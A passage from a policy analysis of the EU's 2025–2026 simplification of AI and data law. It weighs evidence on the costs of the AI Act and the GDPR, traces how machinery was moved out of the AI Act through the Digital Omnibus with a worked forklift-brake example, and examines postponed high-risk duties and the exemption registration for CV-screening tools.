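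The Commission's estimates can be as unreliable as industry's. The Commission says that digital business wallets, which companies would use to identify themselves and exchange official documents, could save up to €150 billion a year if every company adopted them. That equals what appears to be its estimate of all administrative costs under EU law. The claim is hard to believe, even though the wallets might also save costs unrelated to EU law, such as checks between trading partners.

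Estimates for a single company are more useful. The industry letter says that a small or medium-sized company with a high-risk AI system could pay up to €319,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year after that, and attributes the first figure to the Commission's original impact assessment. It also cites a starting cost of €600,000 from a study by the German AI Association and an investor's research institute. That estimate includes more than €200,000 for outside certification, about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, and 10 to 20 per cent of managers' time. Most Annex III systems don't need outside certification, so the estimate is more relevant to a maker of medical devices than to a company that sells hiring software. Siemens could easily afford either sum, but it would be a serious expense for a start-up with ten employees.

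### What companies told the Bertelsmann researchers

*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study commissioned by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, looked at what companies find burdensome about the AI Act. In September and October 2025, the researchers conducted 15 interviews, mostly by video, and held a workshop with 15 participants. They spoke to trade associations, civil society groups and companies, including SAP, BMW, the online bank N26, the translation company DeepL and the forklift maker Jungheinrich.

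Most of the companies supported having an AI law. SAP said it preferred one European act to 27 national ones. Empion, whose AI is used in recruitment, called the requirements "by no means unfeasible" and said it had always documented its systems as part of good engineering.

The companies' clearest complaint was having to prove the same thing twice. N26 estimated that about 90 per cent of the AI Act's conformity assessment overlapped with the risk management rules that German banks already follow. Tiplu, which makes medical software, wanted the body that already inspects its products to check their AI too. It said a second inspection by another body would be extremely burdensome, especially for smaller companies. SAP expected to have to report the same incident under the AI Act, the Data Act and cybersecurity law.

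Companies also struggled to find out what the law required. Some could not tell whether their product was high-risk. The technical standards were late, and a legal technology company expected them around August 2026, when it would have to comply. BMW asked who is responsible when a company substantially adapts another firm's AI model, since only the original developer may know whether the training data respected copyright. Jungheinrich complained about having to write 20 to 50 documents and keep them up to date.

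This supports Busch's complaint about double regulation and extends it to banks and medical software. It also suggests that much of the burden comes from late guidance and poor coordination between laws. If N26 already does 90 per cent of the work under banking rules, supervisors could accept the same documents for both laws without reducing anyone's protection.

Some complaints, though, were about the protection itself, so changing the paperwork cannot settle them. One European AI company predicted that within two years American firms would fully automate employee performance assessments, while European firms would still need large human resources departments because the EU wanted a person involved. For employees whose jobs depend on these assessments, having a person involved may be the law's main benefit.

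Hacker and colleagues want to clarify the Act and remove overlaps without weakening safeguards. They would let sectoral law set more of the detailed rules for already regulated products, which is close to what Siemens wanted. They also propose clearer responsibilities for adapted models, adjusted deadlines, and more technical and financial help for small companies. But they would also add rules, including a separate EU law on AI at work, and they want stable funding so civil society groups can take part in the process.

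The researchers chose their interviewees to cover a range of views. This is a good way to identify the kinds of problems that exist, but it cannot show how common or expensive they are, and the study did not measure costs. The German AI Association supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks. Robert Kilian, one of the three researchers, also co-wrote the study behind the €600,000 figure. In its 2026 statement, the association repeated two of the companies' accounts and called them "representative, not exceptional", but 15 interviews cannot establish that.

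The companies also knew that the Commission was about to propose changes, so they had a reason to stress the difficulties. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights group, told the researchers that many of the delays were closely linked to business itself. He called it "somewhat problematic, even hypocritical" for companies to cause delays and then use them as a reason to reopen the law.

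Some large manufacturers were less worried about the Data Act than Siemens. BMW and Volvo Trucks were among the companies that attended a meeting on data policy held by Commissioner Virkkunen in July 2025, two months before the Act began to apply. According to the European Commission's summary, companies that had to adapt their systems acknowledged the cost but considered it manageable, and they rejected calls to replace the Act with separate rules for each sector. Several participants, as well as small companies consulted separately, feared that manufacturers would use trade secrets as an excuse to withhold data.

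### The cost of duties that do not yet apply

The AI Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply in April 2026, so they could raise costs only if companies prepared for them or if customers and investors changed their plans in anticipation. The Act's bans and staff training duty had already taken effect in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, in August 2025.

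Preparing for the Act costs money. Tiplu's head of compliance told Hacker and colleagues that she had worked with a software developer for about a year and a half to find out how the Act affected the company and adapt its procedures. The developer could have spent that time improving the product. If Parliament and the Council later change the rules, the company may have to redo some of the work.

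Expectations about regulation can also harm business. Tiplu found that customers' tenders had begun to require products to meet all present and future laws, which no supplier can honestly promise. Carsten Kraus, an AI entrepreneur, described clients who wanted a machine to stop if the person in front of it showed a certain facial expression, but did not know whether the EU would allow it. Other companies said they avoided high-risk products altogether. Empion also noticed hesitation among customers, but said it could address their concerns and was not losing deals.

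Some companies responded by doing nothing. Empion complained that firms that took the law seriously were at a disadvantage, because they spent money on compliance while others ignored the law and no authority existed to stop them. The burden in this period therefore fell mostly on careful companies, and earlier guidance and working authorities would help them more than a general relaxation of the rules would.

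The Act's effect on investment is harder to assess. Interviewees said the Act put investors off, especially from young companies, but the study includes no investment figures. To test the claim, researchers would need to compare funding for European companies likely to have high-risk products with funding for similar companies elsewhere, before and after the EU agreed the Act. Even then, the worldwide boom in AI investment would make a modest effect hard to detect.

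Postponing duties gives companies more time but can prolong uncertainty. The German AI Association objected to the Commission's original plan to tie the start of the high-risk duties to a later Commission decision, and asked for fixed dates so that companies could plan. By July 2026 many businesses were unhappy with the simplification process itself. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) summarises Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade associations, which complained that the process was too slow, too costly and too complicated.

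### What happened after the GDPR took effect

The GDPR offers better evidence than the AI Act because it has applied since 2018, long enough for economists to compare business activity before and after. Several studies find that it reduced activity, particularly among small firms and companies that depend on personal data.

In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital, which is money invested in young companies in return for a share of ownership, in EU and American technology companies. After the GDPR took effect, weekly deals in the EU fell by about 18 per cent and the average deal size by about 40 per cent, relative to the United States. The comparison helps to separate the law's effect from worldwide swings in investment, but something else that affected only Europe could also have contributed.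 The study covers only the first few months, when investors knew least about how authorities would enforce the law, and some may have been waiting to find out.

The effect on mobile apps looks larger. For *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to exit, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using an economic model, they estimated that users lost about a third of the value they got from apps. *Rules Without End*, by ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours open markets, also quotes a 50 per cent drop in new apps.

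Google's store serves the whole world, so no large group of apps was clearly unaffected by the law, and the estimate depends heavily on timing. The model also assigns no value to privacy. An app that disappeared because it could no longer sell its users' locations counts as a loss, just like a useful app whose developer couldn't afford a lawyer. Still, it is hard to believe that all the lost apps were harmful, and the study is strong evidence against the claim that the rules do not hamper business.

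In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Mert Demirer, Diego Jiménez Hernández, Dean Li and Sida Peng used records from a large cloud computing provider to compare established companies in the EU with similar ones in the United States. EU companies reduced the data they stored by 26 per cent and their data processing by 15 per cent relative to the American companies. The researchers calculate that the GDPR acted like a 20 per cent increase in the cost of data. The effect on a company's total costs is much smaller, because data is only one of them. Part of the fall in storage was also intended, since the GDPR requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need.

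Large technology companies may have gained from the GDPR at first. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside services that websites use, such as advertising and visitor statistics. Websites used 15 per cent fewer of these services for EU visitors in the week after the GDPR took effect. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, and the market became 17 per cent more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising. Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati expect lawyers to help such companies under looser rules, but lawyers also help them comply with strict ones.

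Other research finds smaller effects or none. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied data from an online travel service in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2023). The number of consumers the service could observe fell by about 12.5 per cent because some people used their new right to refuse tracking. But the remaining consumers were easier to follow over time and worth more to advertisers, which made up for part of the loss. Ran Zhuo and colleagues (2021) found no visible short-run effect of the GDPR on agreements between internet networks to exchange traffic. This is compatible with the findings on app developers, because networks depend less directly on personal data.

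The GDPR also has economic benefits that studies of investment and apps do not measure. CNIL, the French data protection authority, estimated in 2025 that the GDPR's duty to tell people about serious data breaches had prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion of losses from identity theft in the EU. It based this partly on American research into similar duties. CNIL enforces the GDPR and has an interest in showing that it works, but the benefit is plausible, because people who know their details were stolen can change passwords or warn their bank.

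These studies support the claim that the GDPR reduced some investment and innovation, at least for a time. They are weaker evidence of what loosening it would do now, because companies have already paid for their new systems and the firms and apps that disappeared in 2018 will not come back. Commissioner Michael McGrath held a meeting on the GDPR in July 2025, which EDRi, BusinessEurope and DIGITALEUROPE attended. According to the European Commission's summary, participants generally considered the law balanced. Businesses warned that reopening all of it could create uncertainty after they had invested in compliance, although some wanted targeted amendments.

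### Capital, skills, energy and 27 national markets

Europe was falling behind the United States long before most of the disputed laws existed. Funcas reports that the gap in economic output grew from 15 to 30 per cent after 2002. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act can have caused the gap, although they could have made it harder to close.

Mario Mariniello, a fellow at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, told AFP that "the overregulation narrative is overplayed". He accepted that EU laws affected businesses, but also pointed to fragmented regulation, access to skilled workers and a lack of finance for growing companies. ECIPE (2025), which is much more critical of EU rules, names low investment as the main reason why Europe's technology sector contributes less to the economy than America's, though it considers digital regulation a key factor too.

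Draghi gave regulation more weight. His 2024 report argued that EU rules made it harder for young technology companies to grow, and counted about 100 laws aimed at technology. In a speech in September 2025 he said that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20 per cent, which is the estimate of Demirer and colleagues, and called for a pause in the high-risk AI rules. But his report also found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones did, and that Europe needed an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year. The savings in the two omnibus proposals would amount to less than 0.2 per cent of that sum.

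Surveys of companies seem to conflict on how much regulation matters. *Reducing regulatory burden to restore the EU's competitive edge*, by the main European employers' federation, BusinessEurope, reports that more than 60 per cent of EU companies see regulation as an obstacle to investment, and that 55 per cent of small and medium-sized firms call regulatory obstacles and paperwork their greatest challenge. At the Commission's meeting on data policy, a consumer organisation cited a European Investment Bank survey in which a lack of skilled workers came first, energy costs second and regulation fourth. A company can name several obstacles, so regulation can trouble most firms without being their biggest problem. Answers about "regulation" cover building permits, tax and employment law as well as data and AI.

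Fragmentation is partly a problem of regulation, but fewer EU rules might make it worse. SAP told Hacker and colleagues that a start-up that wants to sell in ten countries has an easier time with one EU law than with ten national ones. The GDPR was meant to be such a law, but national authorities interpret it differently, which participants in the data policy meeting said made it harder to build AI products for the whole of Europe. Bruegel supports Draghi's call for simpler and more uniform application of the GDPR, which it expects to reduce costs considerably for digital start-ups. It also warns that strict enforcement of EU privacy and copyright law would make it extremely expensive to assemble the huge datasets that AI developers need. Better coordination would not remove this trade-off.

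Weaker rules could help American technology firms more than European ones. The Jacques Delors Centre argues that American firms are best placed to use new freedoms and legal loopholes in markets they already dominate. For example, a change that let a European start-up train AI on more personal data would also let Google and Meta do so, and they already hold far more of that data.

Domínguez de Olazábal's claim therefore holds only in a narrower form, that the rules are not the main reason Europe trails its rivals and that protecting people's data and rights could cost less than it does now. N26 could save money, at no loss to its customers, if regulators accepted one set of documents under both banking law and the AI Act. Wider permission to use customers' data might also save the bank money, but customers would give up some control over that data.

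## Taking machinery out of the AI Act

The EU has acted on the complaint about double regulation in one sector, machinery. Under an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will not apply directly to AI in machines. The Commission must instead write matching duties into the Machinery Regulation, the EU's machine safety law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Siemens and Germany's machine builders had wanted machinery out of the AI Act. Trade unions, consumer groups and several governments objected, mainly because some protections could be lost in the transfer.

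### When a forklift's brakes count as high-risk AI

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) explained its objection with the example of a forklift, in Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*. The forklift's AI scans for people in its path and applies the emergency brake when a collision is imminent. In the example, the AI fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind a stack of boxes, and the driver has to slam on the brakes. The system keeps no record, so nobody can find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself was at fault.

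Like the AI in the machine press, the braking system is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the sectoral law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for comment in May, a system can be a safety component either because its maker intends it to protect people or property, or because its failure may endanger them, whatever the maker intended. The forklift's braking system qualifies on both grounds. A Commission web page for companies, *High-risk AI in regulated products*, has a very similar example, a camera system that makes an industrial robot stop or slow down when someone comes near.

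AI with a different purpose can also count as a safety component if its failure could be dangerous. AI that saves gas in a household boiler counts if a fault in it could cause an explosion or a carbon monoxide leak. Maintenance software counts if it monitors wear in parts whose failure could injure someone. But AI that plans a forklift's routes to save battery power would not normally count, because a mistake would only waste electricity.

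The Machinery Regulation lists the types of product that can require an outside check. For some of these types, the maker may do the check itself if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write and the Commission recognises. The Commission's draft still treats these types as high-risk, so a maker cannot avoid the AI duties by checking its own product. The forklift's braking system may be on the list, depending on how it works, and the rest of this example assumes that it is.

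The duty to control data quality means training the forklift's AI on images of people as they appear in a real warehouse, including people who are crouching, half hidden or in poor light. The system must also keep logs, allow human oversight, resist tampering and come with instructions that state how accurate it is. After the sale, the maker must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents to the authorities.

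### The same forklift under three versions of the law

Section A of the AI Act's Annex I originally listed twelve laws, including those on machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. The Act's duties apply directly to high-risk AI in these products, on top of the duties in the sectoral laws. Section B covers products such as vehicles, trains and aircraft, and the Act itself puts almost no duties on their makers. The EU is supposed to build the Act's requirements into the sectoral laws for these products "in due course", according to the recitals of the amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). For aircraft, for example, the Commission must take the requirements into account when it adopts detailed safety rules.

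Under the 2024 Act, machinery was in Section A, so the forklift's maker would have had to satisfy both machinery law and the AI Act from 2 August 2027. Machinery law required the maker to assess the risk of the forklift hitting someone. The AI Act would have required it to examine how the AI could contribute to that risk, for example because few of the training images showed people from behind.

The maker would not have had to do everything twice, though. The AI Act lets companies add AI risks to their existing risk assessment and quality management, and it uses the sectoral law's inspection procedure instead of creating a second one. Duplication could still arise in practice, because a body that inspects forklifts would also have had to prove it was competent to assess AI. If a maker's usual inspector could not prove this, the maker might have needed another.

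Parliament wanted to move all twelve laws to Section B. The forklift's maker would then have had almost no direct duties under the AI Act, and any AI requirements would have depended on later changes to machinery law. The Council's presidency, which negotiated for the governments, expected this to exempt the twelve sectors from most of the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future.

The law as adopted moves only machinery to Section B. It requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by a set deadline, through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that Parliament and the Council can block but not amend. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, logs and human oversight. They must also cover quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, and provide a level of protection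 consistent with the AI Act.

| | 2024 AI Act | Parliament's proposal | Law as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws moved to Section B | None | All twelve in Section A | Machinery only |
| Source of the forklift maker's AI duties | AI Act, alongside machinery law | Machinery law, after a later change | Machinery Regulation, after a delegated act |
| Start of those duties | 2 August 2027 | No early date, in the Council presidency's view | By 2 August 2028 |
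| If the EU takes no further step | Duties start anyway | Duties do not start | Duties do not start |

The May agreement also postponed the duties for AI in other products to 2 August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline, the forklift's maker and a maker of lifts will therefore have similar duties from the same day. If it is late, the duties for lifts will still start that day, but those for forklifts will not exist yet.

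The transfer applies only to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine. Software that rates forklift drivers' performance comes under Annex III, so the AI Act still applies to it directly, even if it runs on the forklift's computer.

### From refusal to agreement in two weeks

The Commission's November 2025 proposal left machinery in Section A, so the estimate of €5 billion in savings does not include this change. Industry and some governments pushed for the change. Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* reports that earlier in 2026, ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, asked the EU to clarify how the AI Act overlaps with machinery law and to set more realistic deadlines.

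Parliament adopted its more radical position in late March, and the first trilogue took place on 26 March. In a joint statement of 13 April, published by the software industry association BSA, industry groups endorsed transferring all of Section A.

Most governments did not want machinery taken out of the AI Act. Politico reported on 21 April that ten member states had set out their objections in a paper of about 15 April. This was not the same group of ten as before, although Spain belonged to both. Spain's two positions are compatible, because a government can want clearer rules on the overlap and still want the AI Act to apply directly.

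The Cypriot presidency wrote to the member states' ambassadors on 17 April that there was "no support in the Council" for moving all the laws (Council of the EU, *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026). This probably overstated the agreement among governments, since Germany wanted much more relief for industry. Two days later, Merz promised in Hanover to free industrial AI from its "corset".

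The presidency offered Parliament a compromise that kept all twelve laws in Section A. The compromise would let the Commission switch off particular AI Act duties where a sectoral law already had similar ones. The Commission would also publish guidelines on combining the procedures. A narrower definition of "safety component" would reduce the number of high-risk systems. Parliament's negotiators did not think this went far enough, according to Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026).

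The presidency also asked the ambassadors how much further they would go, and listed four options: offering only the compromise, adding new technical standards to link the AI Act with sectoral laws, clarifying which risks count for machinery and radio equipment, and moving some laws, such as the one on machinery, to Section B.

The ambassadors were due to discuss this on 22 April. The next day Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the governments had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI. Bertuzzi's *EU countries take position on AI Act changes ahead of crunch-time negotiation* (2026) described a slightly softer position, with governments largely opposed to putting AI rules into sectoral laws but flexible on which systems count as high-risk.

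The second trilogue began on 28 April and failed after 12 hours, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that the talks broke down at around two in the morning over Parliament's wish to move the sectoral laws. Neither side could easily walk away, because both wanted to postpone the high-risk duties due to start on 2 August and could do so only by agreeing on the rest of the text.

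Under the deal reached early on 7 May, the governments accepted the transfer of machinery and Parliament gave up the transfer of the other eleven laws. The final law draws on all four of the presidency's options, including the one that the ambassadors had apparently rejected two weeks earlier. Bracy writes in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that Germany had "pushed hard" to limit the AI Act's effect on industry. The approaching August deadline probably also helped produce the deal, because the governments needed an agreement and machinery was a smaller concession than all of Section A.

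The ambassadors confirmed the text on 13 May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety in technical standards, says in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change to machinery had come at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

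### Whether machinery law already covers the risk

Industry argued that machinery should be transferred so that one law, and the authorities who already know the product, would deal with the whole machine. The joint letter from almost 50 associations that DIGITALEUROPE published in March made this argument for every product in Section A. A Siemens spokesperson told Politico that the reform had to deliver on the promise of "stopping double regulation". VDMA, the German association of machine builders, insisted that at least machinery had to be transferred.

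If that proved impossible, VDMA wanted the AI Act to give way wherever a more specific law "wholly or partly" covered the same risk. Under that rule, the forklift's maker could argue that the AI Act's rules no longer apply to the braking system, because machinery law already covers the danger that a truck hits someone. A critic would reply that the general duty to prevent collisions does not require the maker to check whether its training images include people who are crouching.

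*Simplification Without Deregulation*, a paper by Denmark, Slovenia and Spain, sets out the critics' case that two laws can both aim at safe products and still require very different things. Comparing the Machinery Regulation with the AI Act, the three governments find nothing in the former on how to manage training data. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep a register of complaints, whereas the AI Act requires a system for monitoring the product after sale. The Machinery Regulation also requires quick corrective action when something is wrong with a product, but the AI Act adds procedures for reporting serious incidents.

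The comparison supports their main point, though it makes the gap look somewhat wider than it is. Machine makers already have to warn the authorities when a product turns out to be dangerous. The three governments also list registration in the EU's public database as a duty the transfer would remove. That duty applies only to Annex III systems, so the forklift's maker never had it.

They had a better argument about supervision. Aircraft are in Section B, and a public authority has to approve them before anyone may sell them. Makers of Section A products mostly deal with private inspection bodies or check their own work. Moving those products to Section B would therefore lighten their AI duties without adding the strict public approval that Section B products usually need.

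Opponents also expected separate rules to create new work. European standards bodies were already writing standards for the AI Act that companies in any sector could use, including one on quality management. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain argued that these bodies would have to start again for each sectoral law that had its own AI rules. The EU had postponed the high-risk duties partly because the first set of standards was late. The TÜV Association had a similar concern when it warned of a patchwork, and Parliament's proposal could have led to a dozen sets of AI rules.

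Which system is simpler depends on the company. A firm that makes only forklifts may prefer to find every requirement in the Machinery Regulation and deal with inspectors who know its trucks. A firm that supplies person-detection cameras for forklifts, lifts and medical equipment would rather meet one set of AI requirements for all three. VDMA's members build machines, so its preference is understandable, but it does not speak for every company that develops industrial AI.

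VDMA did not get quite what it wanted either. It opposed adding new health and safety requirements for AI as part of the transfer, pointing to those already in machinery law. It warned that the confusion caused by a halfway solution might outweigh the benefits, and said lawmakers should keep the original Act rather than settle for one. The adopted law makes the transfer but requires the Commission to write new AI requirements for machinery.

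For the same reason, the savings are likely to be smaller than industry claimed. In *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement on the day of the deal, DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the end of "double conformity assessment" and said that a typical small manufacturer would avoid up to €600,000 of duplicate costs in the first year. That sum matches the German AI Association's estimate of the whole starting cost of a high-risk system, and only part of that cost is for work that machinery law also requires. Much of the rest will return when the Commission's requirements take effect, because manufacturers will still have to manage their training data and document their tests.

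### What the transfer could leave out

The law largely addresses the objections of Denmark, Slovenia and Spain. The subjects that the delegated act must cover include quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, which were all in the three countries' comparison. The law also adopts several alternatives they suggested, including new standards to link the AI Act with sectoral laws and a single application for inspection bodies that need approval under both.

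The clearest gap is in the warehouse where the forklift is used. Under the AI Act, an employer that uses high-risk AI must follow the maker's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, and inform workers and their representatives before using it. These duties are not on the list of rules that the Commission must carry over, and the Machinery Regulation mainly covers the companies that make and sell machines. Workplace safety law still requires the employer to provide safe equipment and train the drivers, but it may not give drivers the same right to know in advance that an AI system controls the brake.

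The AI Act's fines will not apply to the forklift's maker either. The maker will instead be subject to national penalties under machinery law, which can differ from country to country.

The Commission must also add its new rules as "health and safety requirements", but the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. For an emergency brake, protecting safety and protecting rights largely overlap. If the AI recognises people in wheelchairs less reliably than others, that is both discriminatory and dangerous, so a safety rule can deal with it. The difference could matter more for a machine that treats people unfairly without endangering them, although few safety components are likely to do that.

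ETUC also worried that the same law could narrow the definition of a safety component so far that systems such as the forklift's brake would no longer count as high-risk. The adopted definition still covers such systems because it includes any whose failure would endanger health and safety. It excludes AI that only serves purposes such as convenience, efficiency or user assistance where safety is not involved.

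Some cases will be harder to decide. Suppose the forklift only beeps when someone is near, and the maker sells this as a convenience for the driver. The maker could say that the driver is responsible for looking and that a missed warning adds no danger. But drivers may come to rely on the beep after months of use and look around less, so a failure could lead to an accident. The Commission's final guidelines could clarify whether such reliance counts.

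Agustin Reyna, director general of the European consumer organisation BEUC, objected more broadly. He told the IAPP that the deal removed critical AI systems from the rules and allowed later delegated acts to weaken current safeguards. His second criticism is only partly fair for machinery, because the Commission has to keep protection consistent with the AI Act. Parliament, the Council or a court could hold the Commission to that, but they would have to compare two long technical texts to see whether anything was missing. EDRi's concern that the AI omnibus weakens the Act is therefore reasonable for machinery, even though the law is meant to preserve the level of protection.

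### Protection until August 2028

A forklift with AI brakes must still meet safety law, which is the Machinery Directive of 2006 until 20 January 2027 and the Machinery Regulation from that date. The regulation is better suited to AI because it covers software, autonomous systems and cybersecurity, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks. EUROGIP points out that the regulation's basic health and safety requirements apply in full while the Commission prepares the new ones. The maker must therefore deal with the danger of a collision now, even though no law yet sets out in detail how to test the AI or manage its training data.

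This period results mainly from the AI Act's own timetable, though ETUC describes it as a two-year limbo that the transfer created. The Act's duties for products had not started when the law changed, and lawmakers postponed them by a year for toys, lifts and medical devices as well. If machinery had stayed in Section A, forklift drivers would still have had to wait until August 2028. The transfer adds uncertainty about the final rules and the risk that the Commission will be late.

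In the meantime, a maker can use standards written for the AI Act to show that its system meets the AI requirements of machinery law. This should help companies that had begun to prepare. But ETUC is right that a standard can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one. Until the delegated act applies, a careful maker can follow the AI standards, while a competitor that ignores them may save money and still meet its legal obligations. Empion had complained of much the same disadvantage.

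The Commission would need to adopt the delegated act by about the start of April 2028 to be sure that the rules apply by the deadline of 2 August. Parliament and the Council have two months after adoption to object, and either can extend this by another two. Makers would have only those four months to adapt their trucks and documents, so an earlier date would be much better for them and for workers.

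After the law took effect, ETUC wrote that the Commission had launched a proposal to add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. It wants a clear timetable and a role for unions and safety experts in the drafting. It also wants the EU to be able to update the rules quickly as technology changes, which is close to Busch's complaint in August that legislation lags behind AI. A delegated act suits both concerns, since the Commission can amend it without a new trilogue. That would also make it easier for a later Commission to loosen the requirements, though it would still have to respect the level of protection the law prescribes.

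By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that limit AI Act duties for products still in Section A where a sectoral law gives equal or better protection. These limits must not reduce the overall level of protection. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to combine the paperwork under both laws.

This may settle much of what the May deal left open for medical devices. DIGITALEUROPE called the deal a missed opportunity for device makers, 95 per cent of which are small or medium-sized firms, because they still face overlapping duties. The Commission could bring them closer to the single inspection Tiplu wanted by approving combined procedures and documents, without moving medical devices out of the AI Act.

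## Later deadlines and public registration for high-risk AI

EDRi's campaign on the AI omnibus focused on the uses listed in Annex III, where AI affects job applicants, pupils, migrants and criminal suspects. EDRi wanted Parliament and the Council to reject the whole proposal. They adopted it but left out a change EDRi had strongly opposed, which would have let companies exempt products from the high-risk rules without telling the public. They also postponed the rules by 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for products, and the rules will never apply to some systems.

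### The open letter of 15 April 2026

The letter went to members of the European Parliament and to the governments about two weeks before the second trilogue. EDRi's accompanying statement, *Open Letter* (2026), refers to 41 organisations and experts, but all 41 names on the letter are organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, the European Network Against Racism and the Border Violence Monitoring Network.

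EDRi and the other signatories asked lawmakers to reject the omnibus because of its content and how the Commission had prepared it. They called for the AI Act's registration rules to return in full, and objected that equality and human rights bodies would lose the power to demand documents directly from companies. They also opposed Parliament's plan for the product laws in Annex I, which they said would require thirteen delegated acts and weaken protection for patients. HOPE (2026), the European hospital federation, also wrote to lawmakers about Annex I that month. It had already published a letter with the doctors' organisation CPME on safe and accountable AI in medical devices.

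The Commission's Better Regulation rules normally require an impact assessment and a public consultation before an important proposal. The signatories complained that the Commission had produced no impact assessment and had not consulted the public adequately. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) had asked for both steps four months before the proposal came out. In its June analysis, EDRi added that the Commission had relied heavily on "reality check" discussions with industry and had not made proper use of the AI Act's advisory forum.

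The Commission does not appear to have answered the April letter publicly. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) says the aim is to lighten the burden on people, businesses and administrations while maintaining the highest standards. Instead of an impact assessment, the Commission published a staff working document with estimates of the savings. It had done the same for an earlier omnibus on companies' sustainability duties, which it considered urgent.

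The European Ombudsman did not accept that approach. She examined the sustainability omnibus and two other proposals, on migrant smuggling and farm policy, and found shortcomings that together amounted to maladministration, according to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making*. The Commission had not sufficiently justified the urgency to the public or documented why it departed from its rules. It later accepted that it must record and explain future departures, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. The Commission prepared the AI omnibus in a similar way, though it was not one of the three cases.

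Urgency justifies rushing the delay more than it justifies rushing the other changes. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the omnibus took effect only six days earlier, so a full impact assessment might have come too late. But the Commission had split its sustainability omnibus into a short law that postponed deadlines and a second proposal that changed the duties. It could have done the same for AI and taken more time over registration and sensitive data. EDRi's complaint is therefore largely justified. It also matters for the data omnibus because, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, Parliament could still request an impact assessment of that proposal.

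### How a CV-screening tool can avoid the high-risk rules

Annex III of the AI Act lists software that analyses and filters job applications. A CV-reading tool sold to employers is therefore high-risk unless the company selling it concludes, under Article 6(3), that it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

To reach that conclusion, the company must show that the tool meets at least one of four conditions:

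- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a standard format.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter to applicants.
- It looks for patterns in earlier decisions, such as a recruiter's unusually harsh marks for one group, and does not replace the recruiter's judgement without proper review.
- It prepares for an assessment that a person will make, for example by translating CVs.

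Because the exemption excludes profiling, the automatic use of personal data to evaluate someone, it is not open to software that scores applicants' suitability.

A tool that marks CVs mentioning a required qualification is harder to classify. The company might call the marking preparation, because a recruiter decides whom to interview. But a recruiter with 800 applications may open only the marked CVs, and then the tool has in effect rejected everyone else.

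The company makes the decision itself, and no authority has to approve it before the tool goes on sale. An authority can later overrule the company, and can fine it if it misclassified the tool to avoid the rules.

### What the company must publish

Article 49(2) of the 2024 Act required the company to register an exempted tool in an EU database before selling it. In the entry, the company had to identify itself and the tool, describe the tool's purpose and say whether the tool was still on the market. It also had to state which of the four conditions it relied on, summarise its reasons and list the countries where it sold the tool. Separately, it had to write a fuller assessment and show it to authorities on request.

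The Commission wanted to abolish the registration and keep only the internal assessment. An authority could still ask for the assessment, but it would first have to find out that the tool existed.

In February 2026, 60 organisations and individuals, including EDRi, signed a letter against this change. The European Disability Forum's *A call to EU legislators* contains the text. The signatories warned that authorities would not notice if companies claimed 3,000 exemptions in one country and six in another. They expected careful companies to lose business to competitors that exempted themselves too readily, and pointed out that people affected by a tool would lack the information to challenge its exemption.

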